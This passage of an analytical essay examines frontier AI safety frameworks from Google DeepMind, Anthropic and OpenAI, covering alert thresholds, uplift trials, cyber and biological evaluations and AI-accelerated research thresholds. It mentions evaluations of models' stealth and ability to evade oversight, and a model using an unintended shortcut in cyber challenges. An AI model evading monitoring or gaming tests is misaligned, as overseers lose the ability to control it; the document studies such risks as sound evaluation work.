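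The size of Google's safety buffer has become harder to judge. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) described alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels. If a model stayed under the alert threshold, Google could "assume" that no model developed before the next regular tests would reach the critical level. This relied on approximate continuity, meaning that abilities do not leap between tests. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) kept the thresholds the same distance below the critical levels, but said only that a model was "unlikely" to reach a critical level before the next regular tests. The glossary of version 3.1 places the alerts "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

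A marginal buffer might be enough for a developer who tests very often and elicits very well, but in the first section's example, even full elicitation left a buffer of 2.84 doublings of computing power, which is more than marginal. The new wording may only be loose drafting, since version 3.1 also lets staff test more often or adjust the alerts when progress is too fast for the buffer. The alert is also less definite than in version 2.0, where Google planned a "specific" alert threshold for a set of evaluations. The current one may draw on test results, expert assessments and other sources.

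### Tracked levels below the critical ones

Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind's post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) says these levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own deployment.

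Google runs early-warning evaluations for both tracked and critical levels, but it defines alert thresholds only for critical ones. Staff can therefore see that a model is approaching a tracked level, but there is no preset threshold at which they must act before the model reaches that level.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from GovAI, a research organisation working on AI policy, distinguishes tracked levels from early alerts for the critical levels above them. A tracked level describes an ability that matters in itself, whether or not a critical level is near. For weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the analysis criticises the framework for not explaining the difference in practice. Without that explanation, it is impossible to tell how much warning the tracked level gives of the critical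 one.

The stealth level used to be a critical one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, in almost the same words. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to a second critical level, which covered models that could undermine human control even under monitoring. Reclassifying stealth gave it a formal process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which it had lacked while Google treated it as exploratory, but also put it outside the rules on alert thresholds and safety cases. Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the old level, having solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness.

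Cyberattacks have no tracked level, and the Argon report assesses cyber abilities against the critical level only.

### Why AI research gets different treatment

For most risks, Google accepts that others may try much harder than its own testers to draw out a capability, so its tests have to be conservative. For AI research, however, it does not expect any other group to try much harder than it does, so it may also judge a model by how much Google's own research has sped up.

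This argument is mostly convincing. Engineers who use a model every day and want to get more out of it are probably better at eliciting its capabilities than any group of testers. But their experience shows what a model has already done, which makes it a poor early warning. The definition of the lower critical level for AI research adds to the problem, because a model reaches that level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can therefore confirm that a model has reached it only after the acceleration has begun.

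To get earlier warning, Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of them, with 16 two-hour attempts at each, and usually counted the best attempt. The overall score was well below the alert threshold for fully automating a research team, and Google concluded that the model also could not yet speed up AI progress substantially.

That second conclusion does not follow from the first. Suppose a model makes 60% of research work five times as fast and leaves the rest to people. The research then takes 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 52% as long, so it goes nearly twice as fast although no team has been fully automated. Google's better argument is that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of research, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to help much with the rest. This argument holds only while scores stay low. In the Argon report, Google finds no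 significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but finds that models are taking over some parts of the work while people remain involved.

### The cyber alert since 2025

A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help an attacker gets beyond what is available without generative AI. The main test has 50 hacking challenges. Twelve are hard, and each of those tests a single bottleneck skill, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. By November 2025 Google had added 13 harder challenges that simulate complete multi-stage attacks.

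| Model | Hard challenges solved | Whole attacks completed | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 4 of 12 | not yet in use | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 version | 4 of 12 | not yet in use | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 technical report | 6 of 12 | not yet in use | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | reached | not reached |

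The March version also solved one of 13 hard challenges in a separate test of autonomous attacks. Google later retired that test because it added little to the main one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), from August, reports that the model reached the alert level but not the critical level. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon and at first withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

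In the Gemini 3 Pro tests, a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and models got between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. A challenge that a model solves 1.5% of the time would have a 14% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and a 95% chance after 200. Scores are therefore comparable only between models that had similar numbers of attempts. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut on two of its 11 successes. Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut, and overcounting seems better here than undercounting.

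Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, close to the maximum, but none of the 13 whole attacks. Google could conclude that the model was somewhere between the alert and the critical level, but neither test showed where. Zero out of 13 is compatible with a success rate of up to 21% on similar attacks. It also hides partial progress, much as exact-match scoring does. A model that finds a way in and maps the network but fails at the second break-in gets the same zero as one that fails at the start. Counting completed stages would show progress toward the critical level much better.

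The critical level is itself imprecise, because its definition requires "sufficient uplift" without specifying an amount or a type of attacker. To interpret it, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, split each into seven phases, and asked specialists what each phase cost and how far AI could foreseeably reduce that cost. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and a model halves the cost of phases that account for $400,000 of it. The model saves the attacker $200,000, or 20%. Google could define the critical level as a given average saving across such attacks. At present, cybersecurity experts review the test results and decide whether a model has reached it.

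The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* highlights a clearer definition in Amazon's framework. Amazon's cyber threshold describes a model that helps a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Developers can measure that help in trials that compare people with and without the model. The review's comment that this allows a quantitative assessment is about Amazon, so it doesn't count in favor of Google's elicitation or thresholds.

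About eight months separate the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro, and the alert continued with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first section's definition seems too harsh here, because it counts the first alert as a false alarm if the model was still below the critical level on the next test, as it was. At the 4.7-month doubling time from AISI's cyber tests, eight months is about 1.7 doublings, which would be a reasonable lead. Google also used the time to test more often and speed up work on safeguards, its response to the alert in May 2025, and by November it had a harder test.

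After that first response, though, the alert stopped being informative. Models that scored 4, 6 and 11 out of 12 all got the same result, "reached", despite being very different. I think the alert threshold was about right when it was first reached but too low by the time of Gemini 3 Pro. This is difficult to check because the critical level is vague, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the models still were from it.

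### A warning that the developer can reset

Version 3.1 allows for correcting an alert threshold that is too low. If staff judge that the risk remains acceptable and that the model's abilities "remain distant" from the critical level, the response plan may include updating the threshold to keep the safety buffer appropriate.

There is a good case for raising the alert threshold. If every new model sets off the alert, it can't distinguish between them, and a higher threshold would make it useful again. New evidence may also show that a test was easier than it looked, or less like a real attack. The right threshold also depends on how often the developer tests. In the first section's example, testing after every doubling of computing power instead of every second one cuts the buffer from 2.84 doublings to 1.84. The alert could then move from x = 1.31 to x = 2.31 without any loss of protection.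 This is a realistic reason to move it, since Google did plan more frequent tests after the first cyber alert.

An alert threshold exists partly because developers can misjudge how far a model is from danger, but this clause lets the developer switch the alert off based on its own judgement of that distance. The developer also wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts must take part.

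The clause is also hard to reconcile with the glossary. If an alert comes only marginally before a critical level, a model that has reached the alert can be far from the critical level only if the alert was set in the wrong place. Each time Google used the clause, it would then be correcting an earlier mistake, and it should have to explain that mistake.

Repeated resets add to the risk. If each decision to raise an alert threshold has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, five decisions have a 41% chance of including at least one error. The developer may not notice the error, because an alert with too high a threshold does not go off.

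Something close to a reset has already happened with the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it in 2025. At first Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, the same judgment OpenAI has since made about the cyber abilities of its Astra model. Further analysis convinced Google that Deep Think was below the critical level. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert, although it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about planning DNA cloning and not significantly worse than earlier models on virology troubleshooting.

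Google had revised the framework in between. The old critical level concerned significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one concerns extra expected harm in specified scenarios. Google considers this better calibrated to the real world, and I think it is an improvement. In expert tests, Gemini 3 Pro's help beyond a web search mostly saved time, and accurate answers that mainly save time may add little danger. Still, a model that looked at least as capable on these questions did not trigger the alert because the rule had changed, and an outsider has to trust Google's judgment that the old rule was the faulty one.

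Google kept its weapons safeguards in place after the alert stopped going off, and it could require this whenever it resets an alert threshold. It could also set the new threshold before testing the next model, as Howe did in the induction experiments, and report that model's results against both the old and new thresholds. For cyberattacks, the obvious new threshold is a number of completed stages in the whole-attack challenges, since a model should be able to complete some stages well before it can carry out the whole attack.

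## Biological weapons and the threshold that cannot be ruled out

When Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, it had to choose between treating the dangerous ability as absent until tests showed it and treating it as present until tests ruled it out. Anthropic's first safety policy tried to avoid this choice by setting its warning threshold low enough that some doubt would not matter. By the summer of 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were putting stronger safeguards on models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

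### A buffer measured in computing power

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Unlike the highest biosafety level, which covers known organisms, the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built.

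The policy set a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Models were meant to trigger the warning while they had no more than a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. Anthropic also had to repeat its tests every three months.

Six times is 2.6 doublings, close to the 2.84 that the first section's example needed with full elicitation. The faster progress is, the fewer of these doublings are left to cover weak elicitation and measurement error. As an illustration, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute per year. At that pace, three months of progress uses 0.8 of a doubling and leaves 1.8.

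The harder problem is that a test score doesn't show how much more compute would bring a model to the dangerous level. Suppose that level is a score of 70%, and the alert should come about 2.6 doublings of compute earlier. If scores rise by 10 percentage points per doubling, the alert threshold should be 44%, but if they rise by 20 points, it should be 18%. To set the threshold, a developer has to know how fast scores will rise towards a level that no model has reached.

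In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one unnamed domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so staff relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or using best-of-N sampling (drawing several answers and keeping the best). The latest round of tests had finished three days late.

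Anthropic judged the risk from these problems to be minimal, partly because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale. The three days hardly matter. The other two problems make each other worse, because weak elicitation uses up part of the buffer, and a developer who can't predict how abilities will improve doesn't know how much.

The revised policy doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. With ninefold growth per year, the extra three months use up another 0.8 of a doubling, leaving only one doubling of the old buffer for everything else. The change may still be worthwhile, since the research AISI cites equates better elicitation with 2.3 to 4.3 doublings.

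### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force at the time, committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) gives the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, producing or deploying biological weapons, compared with the online resources available in 2023. The threshold assumes attackers who have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start.

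Nobody can test this directly, and the nearest substitute is an uplift trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. The last column divides each end of the margin by the control group's score.

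| Group | Average score | Multiple of control score | Range of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 25% | 1 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times the control group's score, which is 70% here. Opus 4 scored below 70%, but its margin of error extends above it, while Sonnet 4's does not. The true margins are wider, because these leave out the uncertainty in the control group's score.

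The other evidence was also mixed. All the participants who used Opus 4 made critical errors in their plans. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps, though it still made mistakes that would stop many real attackers. They found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer comfortably rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, but could still do so for Sonnet 4.

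Opus 4 would have passed if Anthropic had compared only its measured score, 63%, with the 70% mark. Ruling out 70% at that score would have required a margin of error below 7 points instead of 13, and therefore about three and a half times as many participants.

Anthropic now gives ASL-3 safeguards to any model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, without repeating the trial. It reserves the expensive trial for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. Nine months after the Opus 4 decision, it still said only that its ASL-3 models "potentially" meet the threshold. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and the tests have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

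The multiple also depends on what the control group can use. If better free tools raised that group's score to 40%, Opus 4's score of 63% would be an uplift of only 1.6, even though the model had not changed. The Frontier Model Forum brief gives this as a reason to fix a baseline year, but warns that a fixed year may become too rigid as the surrounding risks change.

### OpenAI's precautionary High

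OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks, as High in biology. A model is High if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could.

It did the same with GPT-5 in August. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High threshold. GPT-5 scored about 41% on a virology troubleshooting test where human experts average 22%, and it had saturated an older set of written questions. Anterola and colleagues list questioning by experts as the check on practical uplift, not a trial with a control group. As a result, GPT-5 has no measured uplift multiple like the one for Opus 4, and outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

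GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52% on the same virology test. OpenAI again treated it as High, described the biological uplift as modest, and presented its tests as ruling out the next level, Critical. Critical covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people. OpenAI now has to determine whether it can rule out Critical, as it previously had to for High, but at this level the attackers have more skill and the tests are less developed.

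### The two rules on one trial

The Opus 4 trial can show how far the two rules differ. Suppose that the margin of 13 points is a 95% interval, so that the standard error is 6.6 points, and treat the mark of 70% as exact. With a one-sided 5% test, the rules are

present when shown: the alarm goes off if the measured score is above 70 + 1.645 × 6.6 = 80.9%

present unless ruled out: the alarm goes off if the measured score is above 70 − 1.645 × 6.6 = 59.1%

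Opus 4's 63% lies between the two marks. The table gives the chance of an alarm for models with different true scores.

| True score | Present when shown | Present unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 70% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The second rule raises a false alarm more than half the time for a model with a true score of 60%, which is below the mark. The first rule misses the danger more than half the time for a model with a true score of 80%. A larger trial brings the two marks closer together, so the choice of rule matters most where testing is expensive and samples are small, as in biology.

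Whether the false alarms are worth it depends on what the safeguards cost. They pay for themselves if

chance that the ability is present > cost of the safeguards / harm they would prevent if it is present

If safeguards cost $100 million a year and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm a year from a model with dangerous biological capabilities, they are worth having once the chance that the model has those capabilities exceeds 5%. Waiting for near-certainty makes sense only if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm they would prevent.

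Biological weapons could do enormous harm. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some people do attempt it. The safeguards also have drawbacks, since their filters can block legitimate biology. One life sciences company alone may have up to 10,000 exemptions for its staff. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new method that gets past the filters across a range of questions.

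A false alarm of this kind may also be false only temporarily. If Opus 4 was slightly below the threshold, one of its successors may well have crossed it, in which case the mistake put safeguards in place before they were needed.

Precaution prevents harm only as far as the safeguards work. The warning for Opus 4 came early enough, but part of the response to it was missing for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biology filters did not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

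The second rule also gives developers a better reason to test well. A small, noisy trial will rarely show anything, so under the first rule the model is released with ordinary safeguards, while under the second the trial can't clear the model. But this holds only for random error. Weak elicitation lowers the score itself, so a model that scores 45% because nobody tried best-of-N sampling will look safely below 59.1%.

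### Why more knowledge tests do not settle it

Knowledge tests are cheaper than trials, and developers have many of them. They used to be a good way to rule out the ability, because a model that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through a long project. But passing them never proved that a model had the ability, since helping someone takes more than knowing the answers.

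Bayes' rule shows what happens as models improve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and that any model with the ability passes the knowledge test. If only 10% of models without it pass, a pass raises the chance to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

If 95% of models that lack the ability also pass the test, a pass raises the chance that a model has the ability only to 21%. A failure would still rule the ability out, but strong models no longer fail. Every model in Anthropic's comparison, including those with only ASL-2 safeguards, beats the human experts on the virology troubleshooting test, so Anthropic reports the scores only to track the trend.

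A saturated test also covers the wrong part of the problem. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, each with its own chance of success:

chance that the attack succeeds = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose that in a four-stage chain, two stages depend on information and succeed half the time each, and two depend on materials and hands-on skill and succeed 5% of the time each. The whole chain succeeds once in 1,600 attempts. A model that makes the information stages certain raises this to one in 400, and after that no further knowledge helps. If a model instead tripled the success rate at both practical stages, the overall chance would rise ninefold, and a knowledge test might not detect the increase.

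The weak stages offer less protection than this suggests. If a stage has several routes through it, the attacker needs only one to work. Anterola and colleagues also point to laboratory automation and biological design software, which may turn practical obstacles into problems that AI can solve. They consider the practical barriers still real but eroding.

### A new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns novel weapons. Until May 2026, a model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic tested for this in separate trials with PhD-level experts. Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under a mark of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples are small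 and the results have no error margins.

Anthropic could clearly rule the ability out on another criterion, which required the experts' protocols to contain at least 1.8 critical failures on average. With Opus 4.6, they contained 5.6. This failure count is better evidence than a high score on a knowledge test, since a single critical failure can stop a project.

In April 2026, when discussing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that if the threshold's wording was taken at face value, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. It said this very literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text. It did so on May 26, in version 3.3 of the policy.

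In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier. With the model's help, a well-resourced team would have to be able to complete the whole process when it would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. This version lowers the required harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse, but greatly raises the required ability. According to The Next Web, the August 2026 risk report says that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

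thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise they will never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to set the rule off, because the point of agreeing on a response in advance is to honour it when it seems unnecessary. He also worries that the new text looks only at replacing scarce experts and ignores other ways of helping. Both objections seem fair. The old wording was too loose to separate one model from the next, but Anthropic could have treated it as crossed while it wrote a better one.

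The burden of proof has also shifted between the two thresholds. In 2025, doubt about the lower threshold was enough to trigger stronger safeguards, but Anthropic treats the higher, novel-weapons threshold as not crossed despite doubt. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The shift makes less practical difference than it might seem to, because the planned response to the higher threshold is mainly to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

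The evidence behind these judgements is thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the threshold, but notes that the expert exercises may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three assessing chemical weapons. On one automated design task, the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the review's wage estimate of $150 to $250 an hour. The review also found no sign that outsiders had checked the chemical and biological assessment before release.

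### Thresholds from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that different companies share and outsiders can check. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They add this up over the kinds of attack, once with AI and once without, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

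The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview is estimated to add $67.9 billion a year in harm. The reference point is $1 billion, from a California law that uses the figure for damage from a single incident. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them.

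The paper presents these numbers as illustrations. The $500 billion figure has an uncertainty range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, the release factors are the researchers' guesses, and the calculation leaves out everything AI does for defenders. The conclusion about public access is more robust than the numbers, since even the lowest baseline gives nearly $14 billion.

They propose a trigger that doesn't come from this calculation. It is a series of three stages: completing a long attack, finding vulnerabilities independently, and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. A model reaches the first stage when its success rate on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network is distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per attempt and a test set-up fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 completed two and Mythos Preview six. OpenAI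 classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber abilities. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, but it delayed the model's wider release.

One completion in ten attempts is enough to set off the alarm, even though the rule was meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval specified, any success meets that requirement. This may be the right rule for a dangerous ability, but it counts the ability as present only once a test has shown it. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time would go undetected in 35% of ten-attempt tests.

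For biology, none of the three quantities in the formula has been observable. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times, so there is no record of attempts, success rates or harm to check estimates against. Anthropic's August risk report, as thezvi describes it, gives a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade for a catastrophe from novel weapons. Multiplied by $16 trillion, that is an expected harm of $80 million to $32 billion a year, a range that includes the $1 billion reference point. The share of this risk that AI adds is even less certain.

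There is also no biological counterpart to the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that is unsaturated, has been validated across companies and covers the whole process, and found none. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but outsiders can't repeat them. In a 2024 trial, the research organisation RAND compared teams with and without access to the language models of the time and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. RAND graded whole plans, so the trial gives no success rates for the separate stages.

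The paper therefore describes only what a biological trigger should look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with error margins, and a simulation would combine their estimates many times. The trigger would be met if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset threshold, such as a doubling of the chance of success. On its own, this would be a precautionary rule, since as few as a tenth of the simulations would need to exceed the threshold. But the proposal also requires statistically significant uplift at the practical stages, and according to the paper, this second condition will probably decide the outcome. With panels as small as the present ones, uncertainty alone would then prevent the trigger from being met, whereas in May 2025 uncertainty was the reason for protecting Claude Opus 4.

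## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends mostly on how fast its own models are improving, whereas its biological thresholds depend on what a model can do for an attacker. The worry is that models will speed up the research that produces better models, so that every other dangerous ability arrives sooner than anyone planned for. Staff can confirm that Google's lower level for AI research has been reached only once research has sped up. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by counting acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes, and in November 2026 it decided on that basis that it had met the threshold.

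### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI progress as a whole goes twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1 (2026) specified the first meaning, and Version 3.4 (2026) added a second comparison.

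| Version | Progress must be twice as fast as | Effect on the onset |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Early or late, depending on the reading |
| 3.1, 2 April | The pace expected without significant help from AI | Later than on the productivity reading, but expected progress now counts |
| 3.4, 8 July | That pace, and also the fastest earlier pace | The same or later |

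The two later versions also require that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Under both, the threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic called the April change a clarification, but the two readings differ greatly. In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, with computing power and better algorithms each contributing a factor of three. Doubling that pace would fit two years' growth into one, for an 81-fold increase. If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to contribute the remaining factor of 27, equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress.

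Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what this takes from the researchers. New algorithms need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays on its old path, then

labour speed-up = (algorithmic speed-up)²

so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes researchers who work nine times as fast. The same model can be run the other way. Researchers who work twice as fast speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or 1.41, and overall progress by (1 + 1.41)/2 = 1.2. On the productivity reading, then, the threshold would come when progress is about 20% faster than before. On the reading that Anthropic chose, it comes when progress is 100% faster.

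The July change answered a question that had come up in discussion. Suppose AI is helping a great deal, but overall progress is steady or slowing because something else is holding it back. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might simply continue. The comparison is now

threshold met when pace ≥ 2 × the larger of (pace expected without AI's help, fastest earlier pace)

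where the earlier pace must have lasted for at least three generations of models. If a chip shortage would have cut progress to 60% of its fastest earlier pace, and AI brings it back up to 120%, the April wording counts the threshold as met and the July wording does not. If a new training method would have raised progress to 150% by itself, and AI raises it further to 210%, neither wording counts it, because AI has made progress only 1.4 times as fast as it would have been.

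The July revision also made a smaller change. In April, the threshold required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem likely. Every part of the revision therefore moves the onset later or leaves it unchanged. The reasoning is sound, since Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace does not amount to that. But the company made the threshold harder to meet shortly before it might have applied, as it had done in May with the threshold for novel weapons.

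### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it was still using an older, simpler threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff about replacing such a researcher. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out that capability with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

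METR reviewed the argument as it appeared in that month's risk report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

Even if all 16 people had said no, up to 17% of the staff they were drawn from might have said yes (the upper 95% confidence limit), assuming the sample was random. Surveying 200 people would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't make respondents better at judging what a model could do with another few months of tooling.

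METR's more important objection was that the argument left out the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. Google's reasoning about RE-Bench had the same gap. A better survey about replacement would not have answered this objection.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It advised Anthropic to publish other measures that would give earlier signs of acceleration.

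### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By summer AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the open question was whether it had doubled the pace. The August risk report covered models as they stood on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that these included Model 2, an internal model that appeared stronger than Anthropic's best public one and that the company did not plan to release. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing most of the code that went into the company's production systems.

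In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

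METR is right about this. If the errors in the 1.97 estimate are symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 45%. Anthropic had reasons to put that chance lower, but the estimate doesn't come close to ruling out a doubling. Under the rule Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, this uncertainty would have been enough to count the threshold as met, but here the company assumed there was no doubling until one was shown.

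METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed what it described as Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date the risk report covers. If the pace of progress really had doubled, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace.

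### Two slopes on one index

METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Its earlier checks had been much narrower. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own.

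The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original to put models that have taken different tests on one scale. Each model gets a number for its ability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and another, a, for how sharply scores rise:

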